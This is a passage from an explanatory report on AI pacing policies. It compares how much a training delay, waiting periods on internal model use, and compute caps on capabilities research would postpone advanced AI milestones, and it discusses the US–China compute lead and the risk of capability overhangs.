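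| 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | All frontier companies under a proposed US law | About 2 months for SAR, 3.5–5 months for TED-AI |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research from January 2027 | AI companies in general | About a year for the "intelligence explosion" |

The middle column shows who would follow each measure, but the simulation follows a leading company, so each delay is best read as how much later *that company* would reach the milestone. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader's lead limits what it can achieve by slowing alone. If rivals keep to their old dates, then

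industry delay = the smaller of (the leader's delay, its lead over the nearest developer that doesn't comply)

A leader that is three months ahead and adopts the 15% cap alone would therefore delay the industry by three months rather than a year. Almost any lead is longer than the two to three days from Anthropic's training delay, so the industry would be delayed by that full amount, but such a short delay hardly matters.

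If every American company complies, the relevant lead is their lead over China, which Amodei put at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. The delay from a 60- to 90-day waiting period is shorter than most leads in that range, but a year's delay would use up the whole lead, unless Chinese developers also slow down because they have less to copy. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary.

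The AI Futures Project's own proposals mostly apply to whole countries. In August, Lifland and colleagues defined pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level appear within a jurisdiction, and their proposed rules would bind all US companies. One option was a much longer wait, in which companies could use only models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier for AI research. By their definition, a policy could successfully pace the United States even if another country reached the same level first.

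A single developer could also do more safety research without falling behind. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models one AI company and finds that taking compute for safety research from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive, while taking it from capabilities research delays them. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, taking the compute from customers lowers it to 51% in the paper's baseline. A simulation that reported only dates would not show this benefit. The percentages depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, and a real company would lose revenue to its competitors.

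### Why delaying one training run does so little

A six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only about 5% to 7% of that time, because researchers keep running experiments and the run that starts in January can use what they learn. The company can also keep improving models that have already finished pretraining. Lifland thinks the simulation slightly understates the effect on dangerous capabilities.

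Waiting periods have a similar weakness. Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that research carries on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. At a rate of progress of 14 points a year on the Epoch index, the gap is about half a point for a 14-day wait and about 2.3 points for a 60-day wait. If progress became five times faster, the gap for a 60-day wait would be about 11.5 points.

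The delay also builds up, because the company has to wait again each time a new model could have helped with the next one. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait delays SAR by about 14 days and TED-AI by about 28. Gould and Bostock ran the same model and found that this wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. They also found that the 60-day wait delays it by about four months, much less than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped pacing could provide.

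A compute cap is more drastic. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company that isn't pacing spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research, and another 2% goes to serving customers whose data feeds back into training. Cutting this 66% to 15% leaves less than a quarter of the original research compute. A formula that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses for a related purpose gives a rough idea of the effect:

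software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With labour unchanged, the cap would slow software progress to about 51% of its previous speed. If AIs running on the same capped compute did all the research, labour would shrink too and the speed would fall to about 23%. If SAR would otherwise arrive six months after the cap begins, these slower speeds would delay it by 6 to 20 months, so Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year is at least plausible.

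*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a November post by elifland and romeo (2026), rates caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. Politics aside, elifland and romeo would combine the two, because caps slow progress immediately and waiting periods help more in the long term.

The effect of caps also depends less on how much research AI is doing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simple model in which algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute, and AI systems that do research don't speed it up. In that model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of METR's time horizon, and a waiting period that didn't change compute would presumably have no effect. Tadepalli's argument also suggests that caps depend less on AI's share of research. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, but he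 puts the share below 50% after accounting for the extra research compute that faster researchers would need.

Both kinds of restriction need someone to check them. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that even a waiting period is hard to enforce without an audit of the company's compute, because the company could do the forbidden research on unmonitored chips. An audit would also let the first developer to slow down prove to its rivals that it has done so.

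### How much to trust the estimates

According to the project's 2025 description of the model, only some of the parameters come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticised the model's sensitivity to one parameter, which sets whether growth in the time horizon speeds up. Changing it could move the automated coder milestone from 2028 to 2049. In August, the project added two other ways to set that milestone, based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

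Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They now expect SAR in 2027, absent a deliberate slowdown, and give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

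*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) uses a variant of the model in which AIs improve more slowly at judging whether a good experimental result has real value. This change delays the forecast date for TED-AI by 20 months, from June 2027 to February 2029, whereas the waiting periods in the table delay it by five months at most.

The estimated delays are probably more reliable than the dates, since an error in a shared assumption affects the runs both with and without the policy and partly cancels when they are compared. It won't cancel completely, because the benefit of a waiting period depends on how much AI speeds up research, which forecasters disagree about. The ranking of the policies seems more reliable than the exact number of weeks each one adds.

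### Can the United States afford to slow down?

Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought in October 2026, argued that the US can slow its AI development without losing its advantage over China. He took the safety case for pacing as given. In his view, the US advantage comes mainly from having about nine times as much AI compute, which amounts to a lead of several years, rather than from a research lead of a few months.

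The gap between individual companies is smaller. Parrack estimated that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Because extra experiments and researchers don't speed up work proportionally, he thought the extra compute might make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American lab could give up part of its speed advantage to improve safety and security without falling behind.

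The 15% cap might be slightly too strict for this. If the Chinese company also spends 66% of its compute on capabilities research and has no cap, the American company would have about 80% as much research compute. With the diminishing returns implied by Parrack's figures, its research would be about 11% slower. A cap of around 19% would give the two companies equal research compute.

Parrack considers three objections:

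- **China might pool its compute while American companies can't.** He calculates that if China put half its compute into research, a US lab could match it with a small fraction of its own. But this depends on how American companies divide their compute. If five shared it equally, matching China would take about 28% of each one's compute, almost twice what the 15% cap allows.
- **Export controls might fail during the slowdown.** This seems the most serious objection, since his whole argument rests on China continuing to have far fewer chips.
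- **The US might lose its lead by accident.** If American and Chinese AI ended up roughly equal, he argues, the US could still run about nine times as many AI workers. However, nine times as many workers may not make up for falling behind if the other side's AI is much more capable. Slowing down could also protect the lead, by giving companies time to secure their models and methods against theft.

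His argument works much better for a country than for one company, since Anthropic has no 3.5-fold compute advantage over OpenAI or Google.

### Waiting periods and the size of steps

All these estimates are of dates. If a policy delayed TED-AI by four months, the estimated delay would be the same whether TED-AI arrived through many small releases or one enormous one.

Anthropic's training delay shows how a developer's step can get larger when its pace slows. At 14 points a year, three days of progress is about a tenth of a point and six weeks is 1.6 points. If the next model comes out six weeks later but loses only a tenth of a point from the delay, Anthropic's own step is about 1.5 points larger than it would have been. Releasing improved versions of existing models in the meantime would avoid the larger step.

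A waiting period before researchers can use a new model can make steps smaller by weakening the feedback from one model to the next. In this illustrative example, a company releases a model every 90 days, and each gains 3.5 points if the AI that researchers use is as capable as today's best. The gain doubles for every 10 points their AI is above that level. Without a wait, the researchers always use the latest release, but with a 90-day wait they use the one before it, which starts out 2.9 points weaker.

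| Release | Step without a wait | Total gain | Step with a 90-day wait | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 8.0 | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 14.0 | 4.3 | 10.6 |
| 4 | 9.3 | 23.3 | 5.4 | 16.1 |
| 5 | 17.6 | 40.9 | 7.3 | 23.4 |

With the wait, the company needs five releases instead of four to gain about 23 points, which adds three months but reduces the largest step from 9.3 points to 7.3. The public sees these smaller steps only if the company releases each model on schedule. A waiting period on internal research doesn't require a company to withhold the model from customers, but the company may prefer to keep it from rivals. If it skipped the fourth release, the public would face a step of almost 13 points at the fifth.

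Ending the rule is also risky. If the company dropped the waiting period after its fifth release, its researchers could immediately switch to a much better AI, and the next step would be 17.7 points instead of 10.7. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) calls this a capability overhang. A compute cap creates a similar problem, since a company can quickly move chips from serving customers back to research. Limits on training runs let unused algorithmic improvements pile up instead.

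An overhang doesn't have to end in a jump. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a restriction on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the restriction ends suddenly or someone evades it, and if progress can then largely catch up to where it would have been. Shortening a 90-day wait by a week or two at a time, for example, would spread out the gains. Larsen and colleagues add that even a temporary delay can be worthwhile if the benefit of the extra time outweighs the harm from faster progress afterwards.

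The rule's effect also depends on its wording. Amodei's proposal covers models with *significantly* greater capabilities, whereas Lifland generously assumes in his estimate that the wait applies to every incremental improvement. If small improvements were exempt, a company could avoid the wait by training a series of slightly better models and using each one immediately. The exemption would encourage small internal steps but remove most of the delay.

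If only one company waits, the industry's steps may not shrink at all. Suppose two companies start level and release on the same days, but only one follows the 90-day rule. The other leads from the first release, so it sets every record. The industry's steps are then 3.5, 4.5, 6.1, 9.3 and 17.6 points, the same as if neither company had waited.
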